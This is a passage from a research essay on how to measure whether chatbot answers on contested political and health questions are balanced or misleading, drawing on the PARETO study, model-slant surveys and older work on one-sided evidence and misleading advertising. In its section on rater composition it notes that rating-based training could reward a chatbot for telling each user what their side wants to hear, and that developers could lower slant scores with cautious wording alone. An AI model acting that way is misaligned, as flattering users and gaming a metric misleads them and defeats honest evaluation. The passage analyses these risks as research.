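Participants also had to explain in their own words what they liked or disliked. The team sorted these comments with the help of language models, using only clear cases, where a participant's average over the seven statements was at least 0.75 (liked) or at most 0.25 (disliked). By this measure, participants liked 42% of the balanced answers they read and disliked 4%. They liked 34% of the one-sided answers and disliked 14%, counting readers from both sides.

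Participants' comments reflect balance much more clearly than their fairness scores do. Among people who liked a balanced answer, 66% praised it for presenting both sides, compared with 14% of those who liked a one-sided answer. One participant wrote that a balanced answer about taxing the wealthy "did not favor either viewpoint". Participants more often praised one-sided answers for agreeing with them (36%, compared with 10% for balanced answers).

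People who disliked balanced answers often found them oversimplified (45%), unclear (20%) or generic (18%). The 150-word limit may explain some of this, since two arguments, an opening and a closing leave little room for detail. One in ten complained of false balance. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin". On a question of values, this complaint mostly reflects how strongly the participant felt, but on a factual question it could be correct, and the researcher would have to check it against the evidence.

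Few people mentioned sources. Only 3% of those who liked a balanced answer praised its evidence, and 12% of those who disliked one complained that it had none. The answers gave readers little about sources to comment on, so this doesn't show that people are indifferent to information about a source's credibility. It suggests that an open-ended question won't reveal much about whether people value that information unless the answers vary in how much of it they include.

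### Balanced answers that look hostile

Of the people who disliked a balanced answer, 45% called it one-sided or unbalanced, even though it gave each position a paragraph of equal length.

A well-known explanation is the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views on an issue to see even-handed coverage of it as biased against their side. Stray and colleagues, who quote this definition from Perloff's 2015 review of three decades of research, describe the effect as widely replicated. Because of it, two opponents can read the same article and each believe that it favours the other.

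Both sides gave the balanced answers nearly 0.7 in PARETO, whereas a strong effect should have led both to mark them down. Only 4% of readings of balanced answers fell into the disliked category, and the 45% is a share of that group, so clear dislike combined with this complaint accounts for less than 2% of those readings. But the effect concerns people with strong attitudes, and the question that assigned participants to sides offered only two positions, so someone who leaned slightly towards stricter gun control counted the same as a lifelong campaigner. A hostile reaction among campaigners could easily fail to show up in the average.

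People can also disapprove of a balanced answer without showing the hostile media effect. The participant who rejected school vouchers understood that the answer gave two sides, and objected because they wanted only one. Someone showing the hostile media effect would have wanted a balanced answer but thought that this one favoured vouchers.

To tell these people apart, researchers should first ask how strongly participants hold their position. After participants read the answer, researchers should ask which side it favours as well as whether it is fair. If each camp says the text favours the other side, the hostile media effect is a likely reason. If both camps agree on which way the text leans, it probably does lean that way.

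The effect may be a particular problem for source-aware answers. A balanced answer on aspartame says that some experts see little risk. A source-aware answer adds that the evidence of harm is limited, which a worried reader may take as a verdict against his side. But developers should not attribute every complaint of bias to psychology, because some of them are right and developers who dismiss them all will not find out which.

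### Asking which way an answer leans

Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford asked people which way chatbot answers slanted. Participants compared anonymous answers from 24 models head to head on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 Americans, or 18 per person.

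*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Americans of both parties thought most answers leaned left, including those from nearly all the models on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a slant in models from all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in models from seven. Readers saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as much as in Google's, which were on average indistinguishable from neutral.

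The hostile media effect can't fully explain this. It predicts that Republicans will see a slant to the left, and they did, more strongly than Democrats. But it also predicts that Democrats will see a slant to the right, and they mostly saw one to the left too. When people say a text leans towards their own side, they are probably responding to something in it. For instance, an answer from one of Alibaba's models argued for abolishing the death penalty without mentioning victims' families or deterrence.

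In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall describes a repeat of the study with models released by late summer 2025. All the major models except Gemini again came out as left-leaning, and Grok leaned furthest left. In PARETO, Grok was the only model whose default answers got nearly equal approval from both sides. The two studies used different versions of Grok, and one measured political lean while the other measured approval. Approval can also be equal because it is low on both sides, and in PARETO both sides approved less of Grok's answers than of the balanced ones.

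Hall also found that Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers as higher in quality than slanted ones, including those slanted towards their own party. He takes this as a sign that Americans don't want a chatbot that echoes their politics. (He discloses that he is a paid adviser to Meta on unrelated matters.)

This seems to contradict PARETO, where people gave the highest approval to answers that took their side. One possible reason is that the one-sided answers in PARETO argued for the participant's own position on the issue, whereas a Democrat may disagree with a Democratic-sounding answer on, say, school vouchers. People may also use different standards for quality and approval. Hall's comparison could also be partly circular, because someone who likes an answer is less likely to call it slanted.

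An experiment within the slant study avoids this last problem because the researchers changed the answers by instructing models to take a neutral stance. According to Harrison, people then found the answers less biased, higher in quality and more trustworthy. People also said they were more likely to consider using the model. Polarization Research Lab notes that perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

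This is encouraging, but the neutral answers were also more likely to contain words like "balance" and "complex" and phrases like "careful consideration". Readers may have responded to the stronger arguments on both sides, to the cautious vocabulary, or to both. A developer could try to lower a slant score by adding the vocabulary without the arguments. A researcher could test how far that would work by adding only such phrases to a one-sided answer.

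Hall warns that answers people perceive as neutral may not be accurate. When a user asked Gemini in February 2024 whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm to society, it left the decision to the individual, and Google soon corrected this. The slant study mostly used questions that facts can't settle. Hall and his coauthors planned to study questions with clear factual answers next, and he thought people might perceive a plain statement of facts as biased. If he is right, source-credibility context could lower an answer's ratings because it shows which claims have better support.

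Researchers studying how readers perceive answers can't yet avoid these difficulties by replacing the readers with language models. In Hall's research, language models' judgements of political slant often differed from people's.

### Approval from both sides at once

Readers from opposite camps will often disagree about which answer is best, and somebody then has to combine their ratings into a verdict. Stray and colleagues propose a rule that they call maximum equal approval. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the average approval that answer y gets from the two sides. The rule selects

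y* = the answer y in P for which |s₁(y) − s₂(y)| is smallest

P is the Pareto frontier, the set of answers that no other answer beats. One answer beats another if it gets higher approval from one side and at least as much from the other. From this set, the formula picks the answer whose approval is most even between the two sides.

We can try this on the averages in the table. The balanced answer beats Gemini's default outright, since it does better with conservatives and equally well with liberals. It also beats Grok's default, and Claude's default beats Llama's in the same way. That leaves the balanced answer, the two one-sided answers, and the defaults from Claude and GPT. The balanced answer wins because its gap of 0.01 is by far the smallest of the five.

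Grok's gap is also 0.01, but its approval is only 0.60 and 0.61, which shows why the rule needs the frontier. If the rule used only the gap, an answer that everyone disliked equally would count as ideal, and perhaps a refusal to answer would too.

Stray and colleagues applied the rule to each issue separately. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues and won on 12. No other type of answer won more than three. The balanced answer still won on 12 issues when they measured the imbalance by the ratio of the two scores, or when they chose the answer with the highest minimum score.

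One advantage of the rule is that it works in countries without an American left and right, because applying it requires knowing only who takes which side on an issue. It also gives a small group as much weight as a large one. Stray and colleagues argue that neutrality exists to keep the trust of both sides, so that people who disagree can go on using the same source of information. If we accept that purpose, it makes sense to measure neutrality by approval.

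But the rule is based only on people's reactions to an answer, not on the evidence for it. If one group believed that aspartame causes cancer and another didn't, the rule would select the answer that the two groups found most equally acceptable, regardless of what IARC and JECFA had found. If the first group became more convinced, the selected answer might change even if there were no new toxicological evidence.

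Stray and colleagues know that approval isn't the same as truth, and they restricted the study to disputes about values. They expect the rule would still encourage accuracy in factual disputes, because people will object to misleading arguments from the other side and to weak arguments for their own. This is a reasonable hypothesis, which they leave for future work. However, people can object only to problems they notice, and they can easily overlook a missing safety limit.

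### How the mix of raters decides the winner

Developers who train chatbots on ratings don't usually weight the two sides equally. If they simply average over everyone who took part, the result depends on who that was. Let p be the share of raters who are on the liberal side of an issue. With PARETO's averages, the overall approval of two of the answers is:

liberal one-sided answer: 0.75p + 0.47(1 − p) = 0.47 + 0.28p

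balanced answer: 0.69p + 0.68(1 − p) = 0.68 + 0.01p

With equal numbers of liberal and conservative raters, the balanced answer scores higher, by about 0.69 to 0.61. The liberal answer scores higher once the liberal share of raters, p, passes about 78%, the point where 0.27p = 0.21. The same calculation for the conservative answer gives a threshold of 78% conservative raters. Between those thresholds, the balanced answer scores higher than both.

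An answer with a milder slant can outscore the balanced answer with a smaller majority of like-minded raters. GPT's default answers scored 0.72 with liberals and 0.60 with conservatives, and they outscore the balanced answer overall once about 73% of raters are liberal.

The threshold also falls when people care more about hearing their own side. In general it is

threshold = gain / (gain + loss)

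where the loss is what the favoured side gives up when it gets a balanced answer, and the gain is what the other side receives. On average these are 0.06 and 0.21. Suppose that conservatives' 26% loss on abortion means 0.26 on the approval scale, and that liberals gain the usual 0.21. The conservative answer would then win with only 45% of raters on its side.

A group of raters could plausibly lean to one side politically. Stray and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and their pilot studies attracted too many liberals. For the main study they set quotas of 45% conservatives, 15% moderates and 40% liberals. The places for liberals and moderates filled within a few days, but the team had to raise the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 to find enough conservatives. A company that needs ratings quickly may not take such steps to balance its raters.

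If raters choose between two answers instead of scoring them, a one-sided answer may need only a bare majority to win. Suppose every liberal slightly prefers the liberal answer and every conservative strongly prefers the balanced one. The liberal answer then wins if more than half of the raters are liberal. We can't tell from PARETO's averages how close real readers come to this extreme case, because nobody in the study chose between two answers.

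A chatbot can also give different answers to different people. If it gave conservatives the conservative answer and liberals the liberal one, it would score 0.74 with conservatives and 0.75 with liberals, against 0.68 and 0.69 for the balanced answer. Because it would score higher with both sides, balancing the pool of raters or reporting the results by side wouldn't remove its advantage. The chatbot wouldn't have to ask about people's politics, since many questions in PARETO make the asker's opinion obvious.

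Stray and colleagues are more optimistic, because they doubt that a loss of less than 10% would drive many people away from a balanced chatbot. They may well be right about users, but even a difference that small could encourage sycophancy in a chatbot trained on ratings.

### Chatbots that agree, disagree or do both

A small experiment tested something like this personalised chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people each talk to one of three chatbots, for five to ten rounds, about whether economic growth helps to protect the environment. The reinforcing chatbot agreed with whatever the person said and added another argument for it. The opposing chatbot always disagreed, and the balanced one gave an argument for and an argument against. Participants then discussed the topic with a member of the research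 team before filling in a survey.

On a seven-point scale of trust, the balanced chatbot averaged 5.49, the reinforcing one 5.17 and the opposing one 4.56, although the arithmetic above would lead us to expect the reinforcing chatbot to do best. The opposing chatbot scored significantly lower than the other two, which didn't differ significantly from each other. This doesn't refute the arithmetic, because trust isn't the same as approval and few people have passionate views on the topic, but it does show that agreeing with everybody won't always earn a higher score.

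The trust questions covered whether the chatbot's advice seemed credible and objective. The reinforcing chatbot, which gave each person only their own side of the argument, scored about as well on these questions as one that gave both sides. The experiment had fewer than 30 people per group, so it could have missed a modest difference, but PARETO's fairness scores are consistent with this result.

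The opposing chatbot, which people trusted least, seems to have influenced them most. After the conversation, 59% of those who had talked to it changed their position or became unsure, compared with 33% for the reinforcing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. The paper's summary table describes the opposing chatbot as significantly more influential than both of the others, but the statistical tests found a significant difference only between it and the balanced one. Even that difference has a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after the correction for multiple comparisons that Song and colleagues applied elsewhere in the paper.

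A change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement, especially on a question without a definite answer. Still, eight of the 14 people who found the opposing chatbot helpful for the discussion credited its logic and reasoning. Its low trust score may partly reflect the study's design, which required it to disagree with whatever people said. It therefore switched sides when they did, and one participant called it unreliable for adopting her opinion as soon as she questioned it. The participants were students at selected institutions, talking to GPT-3.5, a model that was already several generations old when the study appeared. A current chatbot that disagreed consistently and gave its sources might earn more trust, or it might annoy people more.

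## Asking readers whether an answer misled them

The man who decided from the one-sided aspartame answer that his diet cola was dangerous had no reason to suspect that the answer left anything out. If a researcher asks him whether it misled him, he will sincerely say no, so the question is least reliable for the readers who were misled.

Some readers get suspicious, and ratings can show this. How many do seems to depend on the wording of the question, the topic, and how visible the gap is.

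### What the wording gives away

Researchers could ask readers whether they agree with any of these four statements:

| Statement | What agreement can show | What the statement suggests to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| "This answer misled me" | She has found out, or suspects, that it gave her a wrong idea | Someone fooled her, which many people won't like to admit |
| "This answer could mislead others" | She sees a flaw, whether or not it affected her | Other people know less than she does |
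| "This answer tells the whole story" | She isn't aware of an important gap | A short answer can be complete |
| "Important views are missing" | She knows or guesses that there is another side | There may be another side |

Readers who can truthfully agree with the first statement have usually stopped being misled, at least in part. Counting the readers who agree therefore leaves out those who are still misled.

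Asking readers whether an answer would mislead other people lets a toxicologist report a flaw that didn't mislead her, but she has to guess how strangers would read the text. People aren't especially good at judging answers for someone else. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) compared users' ratings of their own conversations with outside assessors' ratings, and looked closely at 33 conversations where the two ratings differed by at least two points. The main reason for the gap was that users and assessors differed in how well they tolerated long or short replies. The assessors also overlooked some faults that had bothered the users, including "unilateral" replies.

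No 90-word answer tells the whole story, so a reader who takes the third statement literally will reject it for every version. Only the difference in responses between versions is therefore informative.

The fourth statement is the most useful for detecting omissions, but also the most leading. A reader may agree because she noticed a gap, because the question suggested one, or because she wants the answer to include a fringe theory. The remedy is to ask readers which views are missing. A reply such as "what the other UN committee found" shows that the reader detected the omission, while "probably the industry's side" is a reasonable guess.

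Researchers can avoid any hint that views are missing by asking about the reader instead of the answer. *The More Insufficient, the More Avoidance?*, a paper on how people seek information during acute risks, describes felt insufficiency as the gap between what people think they need to know and what they already know. A reader could rate both from 0 to 100. If the man with the diet cola rates both at 60, he feels no gap.

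It also matters whether a question is about the amount of evidence or how the writer chose it. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate concealing evidence from selecting it out of a larger pool. A long answer with ten carefully chosen studies conceals less than a short one but may be just as slanted, and asking readers "Did it give you enough information?" wouldn't reveal the slant.

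However the questions are worded, the suggestive ones should come last. It makes sense to start with "Is there anything else you would want to know before deciding?", then ask about completeness, and finally mention missing views or being misled.

### Do readers notice a missing viewpoint?

The most direct evidence is encouraging and comes from *Can Users Detect Biases or Factual Errors in Generated Responses* (2024). Łajewska, Balog and colleagues wrote three versions of an answer to each of ten questions. The first version covered several viewpoints equally, the second mentioned several but elaborated on only one, and the third gave a single viewpoint. For the question of how Watergate affected President Nixon's legacy, the first version described both his disgrace and his later partial rehabilitation. The second focused on the disgrace but mentioned that he had created the Environmental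 Protection Agency, and the third covered only the disgrace.

In September and October 2023, 27 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each read one version of the answer to every question, seeing a mix of good and bad versions. They rated on four-point scales how diverse each answer's viewpoints were, how transparent it was about them, how balanced it was, and how satisfied they were with it. This produced 270 sets of ratings, nine for each answer.

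The version of the answer had a medium effect on ratings of diversity and transparency, which the paper defines as accounting for 6 to 14% of the variation in ratings, and a small effect (1 to 6%) on ratings of balance. Łajewska and colleagues conclude that readers can correctly identify problems with diversity and balance.

The sample is small, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the result, since the p-values round to zero. Those p-values may be too low, because the analysis didn't account for each person supplying ten of the ratings. The main problem is that we don't know how far a result from 27 people and ten questions applies to other people and questions.

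Łajewska and colleagues also made the flaws easy to spot, as they acknowledge. They had doctoral students study the source material for 12 questions and rate the versions, then dropped one question because its single-viewpoint answer seemed too balanced. This is a reasonable way to check that a text matches its label, but it removes the cases where an omission is hard to see.

Some of the questions also made one-sided answers easier to spot. Someone who reads "What are the pros and cons of GMO food labeling?" expects two sides and can see when one is missing. Another question was about what other philosophers think of one of Nick Bostrom's arguments. Someone who asks whether aspartame causes cancer has no such cue. After rating the first few answers for diversity and balance, the workers also knew what to look for in the rest.

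The analysis also can't separate the effects of diversity, balance and their interaction, because the study has only three of the four possible combinations of diversity and balance. The fourth is missing because a text with a single viewpoint has nothing to balance. The missing combination is almost certainly why the results table gives balance a p-value of exactly 1.000 for all four ratings, so these values don't show that readers ignored balance. Comparing the first version directly with the second would isolate the effect of balance, and comparing the second with the third would isolate the effect of diversity.

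The study shows that people can notice a one-sided answer when the question leads them to expect several sides and the rating form asks about it. Workers who noticed were sometimes satisfied anyway. Of their 64 written complaints about a lack of diversity, 21 came with a satisfaction rating in the upper half of the scale.

### Factual errors and bad sources

Łajewska and colleagues ran a companion study in which 96 workers gave 960 sets of ratings. It used ten other questions, with correct or incorrect answers shown with or without a source. In one question, the user wanted to combine hiking with Malbec wine. The correct answer was Mendoza in Argentina, and the incorrect one was Penedès in Spain, where nobody produces Malbec. The source for the incorrect answer was a real page about wine tours in Penedès, and workers could click on it.

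Neither the errors nor the sources made much difference to how accurate readers thought the answers were, how confident they felt about them, or how satisfied they were. The paper states that users "cannot recognize factual errors" and reports no statistically significant effect. But its table gives p = 0.014 for the effect of factual correctness on perceived correctness, which is below the paper's threshold of 0.05.

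The likely explanation is that the effect was statistically significant but negligible. The next column of the table has a dash instead of an effect size. With 960 ratings, a p-value of 0.014 corresponds to an effect that accounts for about 0.5% of the variation, and the paper calls an effect small only from 1% upwards. Another row, with p = 0.048, also has a dash.

Even the statistical significance is doubtful. The table reports tests of nine effects in this study. If none were real, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be about 37%, treating the tests as independent. A Bonferroni correction for nine tests would require p below about 0.006. In addition, the team collected data from 60 of the 96 workers after an analysis of the first 36 showed that the study lacked statistical power. Adding data after looking at the results makes false positives more likely.

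Readers didn't reliably notice errors, but "cannot" is still too strong. The effect of an error depended on the question (p = 0.002), which suggests readers may have caught some errors and missed others. An average over ten questions doesn't show this.

The finding about sources is harder to interpret. Łajewska and colleagues asked readers how confident they were in the answer's accuracy, not whether the source was valid, because asking about the source would have prompted them to click the link. But we can't tell from their answers whether readers never noticed that a source was missing or noticed and didn't care. Some probably noticed and didn't care, because readers commented on a missing source 21 times, and only four of those comments came with a low satisfaction rating.

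*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts*, a randomised experiment by Allen, Tohidi and colleagues (2025), shows that a message can change minds without containing errors. This is more of a worry if readers overlook missing viewpoints, and older psychological research gives reasons to doubt that they notice them as reliably as Łajewska's first study suggests.

### Knowing that half the case is missing

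Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, removed the central difficulty by telling people when they were getting only one side. Students read about six legal disputes. In one, a union representative sued a drugstore chain for false arrest after a manager had him handcuffed for talking to employees on the shop floor. Everyone read the background. Some students then read only the plaintiff's arguments or only the defendant's, and others, the "jurors", read both and voted.

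The students who saw only one side had to predict how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff. The instructions repeatedly stated that the jurors had seen more than the students had. The missing arguments were also easy to anticipate, since each side's case added no facts to the background.

Students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments predicted 12.3 votes on average, and those who had read only the defendant's predicted 9.5. Jurors predicted 11.3. The students with one side were also more confident than the jurors. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave one 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for the jurors. The difference is modest, but people who know they are missing half the arguments should have given a wider range. In a later experiment, in which actors delivered longer arguments on video, the gap between the two one-sided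 groups' predictions grew to nearly five votes.

The bias was largest when the two sides were about equally persuasive, which is a concern for contested questions. In the last experiment, Brenner and colleagues reduced it with a simple question. Before making a prediction, half the students rated whether the other side's arguments were likely to be weaker or stronger, and this cut the gap from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, they expected the missing side to be only slightly weaker, so the students who weren't asked had probably failed to think about the other side more than they had underrated it.

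A reader can correctly tick "important views are missing" and still come away with a belief that leans towards the views she read. The rating question may also change her beliefs. If she answers it before the researcher measures them, it could work a little like Brenner's remedy and make the answer look less misleading than it would be outside the study.

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) studied the more common situation, in which nobody mentions that anything is missing. In the study, 1,261 Americans read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could merge with another or stay separate and hope for rain. The control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate, and one neutral point. The other groups read the neutral point and only one side's arguments.

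People who read half the arguments felt as well informed as people who read all of them, with an estimated difference of 0.00 on a 0-to-1 adequacy scale (95% confidence interval about ±0.02). They also felt equally competent to decide. But their recommendations depended heavily on which arguments they had read. Merging was recommended by 55% of the control group, who read all the arguments, compared with about 88% of those who read only the case for it and 23% of those who read only the case against. People who read half the arguments were also more confident in their recommendations, averaging 71 out of 100 compared with 65 for those who read all of them.

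The adequacy scale is an imprecise measure for our purposes because it combines five judgements, including whether the information was relevant, believable and trustworthy. An article can be all three and still leave out important information. The researchers also asked participants more directly whether they understood enough of the key details and whether they still had questions. In every group, the average was about two thirds of the scale for the first question and half for the second. This at least suggests that the adequacy scale didn't miss a big difference between the groups.

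The school was fictional, so participants had no opinions about it and no knowledge to compare the article with. A reader who knows nothing about sweeteners is in a similar position on a question about aspartame. But on abortion or gun control, most people could name an argument for the other side without help.

### When people see through selective truths

In principle, a listener can do better than these experiments suggest, even without knowing the missing facts. *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a researcher funded by a drug company who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. A credulous listener assumes he is trying to be informative, while a vigilant one considers what else he could have said. "Most patients improved" would have served him better, so the vigilant listener infers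 that he presumably avoided saying it because it was false.

Barnett and colleagues (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, put this kind of reasoning into a formula. If a speaker wants his listener to reach conclusion w\*, the persuasive value of a statement u is

U(u) = ln P(w\* | u)

where P(w\* | u) is the probability that a listener who takes u literally would then give to w\*. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that "some patients improved" raises a literal listener's belief in the drug to 60% and "most patients improved" raises it to 90%. The values are ln 0.6 = −0.51 and ln 0.9 = −0.11. A speaker who wants to persuade but not to lie will therefore say "most" whenever it is true, and a listener who understands this will treat "some" as a bad sign.

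Fang and colleagues simulated credulous and vigilant listeners. The credulous ones learned quickly from cooperative speakers, but speakers with an agenda easily persuaded them. The vigilant ones took longer but got closer to the truth, even when the speaker only wanted to persuade. These simulations show what a careful reasoner could do, but they don't show how people respond to chatbot answers.

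*Under the Influence* (2026) reviews research showing that people make allowances for a speaker's incentives. For example, they find scientific work less credible once they learn that a private company funded it. But the paper also cites newer work by Fang and coauthors that found a gap in listeners' vigilance, which speakers can exploit if they anticipate how listeners will reason.

All of this requires the reader to suspect a motive. Someone who reads a leaflet from a soft drinks company knows what the company wants, but may well assume that a chatbot has no stake in aspartame and take its selection of facts as representative. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argues that people check a claim carefully only when their suspicion passes a threshold, because checking takes effort. Fluency and confidence are useful signs of reliability in human speakers,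 since a person who is confidently wrong loses reputation. A chatbot trained on what readers prefer can sound fluent and confident without that risk, so readers may never become suspicious enough to check what it says.

### Why the results differ

*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of vigilance, which may help explain the conflict between Łajewska's viewpoints study and the others. Vigilance towards the source concerns whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, while vigilance towards the content concerns whether a message fits what the listener already knows. None of the readers in these studies had much reason to distrust the source, and what they could notice in the content depended on what they knew and on the question they were given.

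Łajewska's workers could see that an answer about pros and cons listed only pros, but they had to know about wine or follow the link to see that Penedès produces no Malbec. Gehlbach's participants could have guessed that there was a case for the other option, but the researchers asked whether they had enough relevant, believable information, not whether a side was missing. The form of the question may explain much of the difference. In PARETO too, readers' written comments reflected balance much more clearly than their fairness ratings did.

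Brenner's students differ from both groups because they knew about the omission and were still biased, which suggests that noticing a gap and correcting for it are separate steps. Łajewska and her colleagues measured only whether readers noticed a gap, so their study does not show that readers are safe from one-sided answers.

Unlike Brenner's students, chatbot users can ask for the other side, but the reply comes from the same chatbot. In *Feeds of Distrust* (Govers, Pareek and colleagues, 2025), participants read news articles that took a position and then talked to a chatbot that also took one, and they readily adopted the biased chatbot's narrative. A conversation can therefore still be slanted, and if the chatbot sounds helpful throughout, the user may have even less reason to feel misled afterwards.

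### Rating the answer again after disclosure

If readers can't judge omissions they don't know about, a researcher can use a second rating after disclosure, in which readers rate an answer, learn what it left out, and rate it again. The man with the diet cola would first rate how misleading he found the one-sided answer. He would then read about JECFA's daily limit and how many cans it would take to exceed it, and rate the answer again.

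If a reader rates the answer as much more misleading the second time, it left out something that he considers important and hadn't noticed was missing. If his rating is low both times, the omission doesn't bother him, perhaps because he never drew the alarming conclusion. A reader who rates the answer as misleading both times had probably noticed the gap from the start, though only her written explanation can confirm it.

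Readers of the full, source-aware answer also need to see a note headed "What this answer left out", because such a note will probably make people more critical of whatever they read before it. Every answer omits something, so the note can be truthful. For the source-aware aspartame answer, it could mention a relevant omission, that two participants reportedly had undeclared industry ties. If this note raises the misled rating as much as the note about the missing safety limit does, readers are reacting to the act of disclosure rather than to the importance of the omitted fact.

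Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes, helps with the analysis. Call it a hit when a reader says the one-sided answer is misleading, and a false alarm when a reader says this of the full answer. The measure of discrimination is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. A d′ of 0 means that readers can't tell the answers apart. The percentages below are invented:

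| | One-sided answer called misleading | Full answer called misleading | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 30% | 20% | 0.32 |
| After a general warning that chatbots leave things out | 50% | 38% | 0.31 |
| After disclosure of the specific omissions | 65% | 25% | 1.06 |

For the first row, z(0.30) = −0.52 and z(0.20) = −0.84, so d′ is 0.32, which is poor discrimination. Under the usual assumptions, a reader with this d′ who compared her impressions of the two answers would pick the one-sided one as more misleading 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

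After the warning, the share of readers who call the one-sided answer misleading rises from 30% to 50%, but readers also become more suspicious of the full answer, and d′ doesn't improve. After the disclosure, the hit rate rises by 35 points and the false alarm rate by only 5. At the resulting d′ of 1.06, a reader shown both answers would correctly pick the one-sided one about 77% of the time.

*The Cognitive Processing of Misleading Advertising in Young and Old Adults* (1987) measured people's susceptibility to misleading techniques separately from their ability to tell misleading claims from acceptable ones. It also found that younger adults did better than older ones only when they could look at the advertisements while answering. A study of chatbot answers should therefore keep the text on the screen during both ratings, or it will partly be testing memory.

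The d′ after disclosure measures how far readers agree that the omission matters, not their skill at noticing it, because the researcher has just told them what was missing. Some of that agreement may come from politeness or irritation. Gehlbach and colleagues split each one-sided group at random, so that half rated the adequacy of their information straight away and half first read a second article with the missing arguments. They didn't ask the same people twice because participants might have felt that the experimenters were trying to trick them.

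The same approach would work here. Some readers rate the answer both before and after seeing the disclosure, while others see the disclosure first and rate the answer once. If the two groups' final ratings agree, answering the earlier question had little effect on the later rating.

The disclosure also needs neutral wording. People judge paltering, which is misleading others with true statements, harshly, according to a PsyPost report on work by Todd Rogers of Harvard. "The chatbot concealed the following" would invite that judgement, whereas "The answer did not include the following" leaves it to the reader. The omitted fact also has to be strong, because a weak one could make the original answer look better. In experiments on two-sided disputes, McKenzie, Lee and Chen (2002) found that hearing a weak case for one side often made people more confident in the other.

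Gehlbach's experiment suggests that learning about a serious omission may change what people would do without reducing their confidence very much. After the second article, the two groups' recommendations were no longer distinguishable overall from the control group's, although about two thirds of the participants kept their first choice. Their average confidence fell only from 71 to 67.

### Measuring the false belief instead

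Advertising researchers faced the same difficulty decades ago, and some stopped asking people whether they felt misled. In *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981) define an advertisement as misleading if it "creates, increases, or exploits a false belief" about how a product will perform. They tested for this by comparing the beliefs of three groups of people, who saw the original advertisement, a corrected version, or neither.

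Researchers tested ten magazine advertisements on members of church, parents' and women's organisations around Chicago, and included 82 of them in the analysis. An advertisement for Dole bananas claimed that a banana had about 85 calories, but a medium-sized one has 101. The advertisement clearly created a false belief. Among people who saw it, 92% thought a banana had fewer than 100 calories, compared with 44% of those who saw no advertisement and 20% of those who saw a corrected version. Half of those who saw the original answered exactly 85.

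The Carlton cigarette result is closer to the problem of one-sided answers. The advertisement correctly presented Carlton as the lowest-tar brand and listed the tar in six rival brands, but it left out the rivals that came closest. Readers could easily conclude that every other brand had at least five times as much tar. Of those who saw the advertisement, 92% overestimated the tar in the second-lowest brand, but so did 94% of those who hadn't seen it, so a simple before-and-after comparison would not have shown that the advertisement was misleading. When readers saw a corrected version that listed the lowest-tar rivals, the figure fell to 40%.

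Russo and colleagues call this exploitive misleadingness, because the advertiser takes advantage of a false belief that people already hold. Two of the ten advertisements led to more false beliefs than seeing no advertisement, and four others led to more than their corrected versions did. This probably matters for aspartame too. If many people already think that a daily diet cola is dangerous, a one-sided answer might barely strengthen that false belief but still fail to correct it as a better answer would have.

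Their method can be applied to chatbot answers with few changes. The source-aware answer serves as the corrected version, and a group that reads no answer shows what people already believed. Russo and colleagues also checked that their corrections did not reduce belief in the advertisements' legitimate messages. The share of people who believed those messages was 73% for both versions. For aspartame, the equivalent check is whether readers of the source-aware answer still learn about IARC's classification.

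Russo and colleagues deliberately did not specify how many misled readers are too many. They thought no single percentage could serve as a cut-off, because the number depends on how much harm the false belief does. They limited their test to whether an advertisement misleads at all, and left regulators to judge how serious the deception is. According to Andrews and Maronick (1995), the US Federal Trade Commission doesn't strictly require consumer research in deception cases, but often gives it substantial weight when the disputed claim is only implied.

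The groups in this experiment were small, mostly about 20 people per version, so a failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. The method also works only where researchers can establish that a belief is false, so it can't be applied to the parts of a dispute that are about values. Participants read every word because the researchers paid them for correct answers, which is not how people read advertisements or chatbot answers.

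The wording of a question can also distort measurements of belief. Russo and colleagues imagine a lottery advertisement that dwells on what the winner could buy. If a researcher then asks people to estimate their chance of winning, most will correctly say that it is small, because the question reminds them of the odds that the advertisement made them forget. *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims* (Johar, 1995) describes the opposite error. People who paid little attention to an advertisement may infer its implied claim only when the researcher asks about it, and then appear to have been deceived by the advertisement.

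Asking a question can remove a false belief or create one. Russo and colleagues saw no general solution and recommended finding a subtle question for each case. For aspartame, researchers might ask what a friend who drinks a can of diet soda a day should do, and mention cancer only afterwards.

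## Measuring what readers understood, and what they think they understood

A reader can avoid the false belief that a daily diet cola is dangerous and still not know why IARC and JECFA reached different verdicts. Researchers can ask readers how well they understand the question (their judged understanding) and can also test them on the evidence and the disagreement (their tested understanding). Testing takes more work because someone has to write, check and mark the test, whereas asking takes one line on a questionnaire.

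### Why "I understand this better now" is weak evidence

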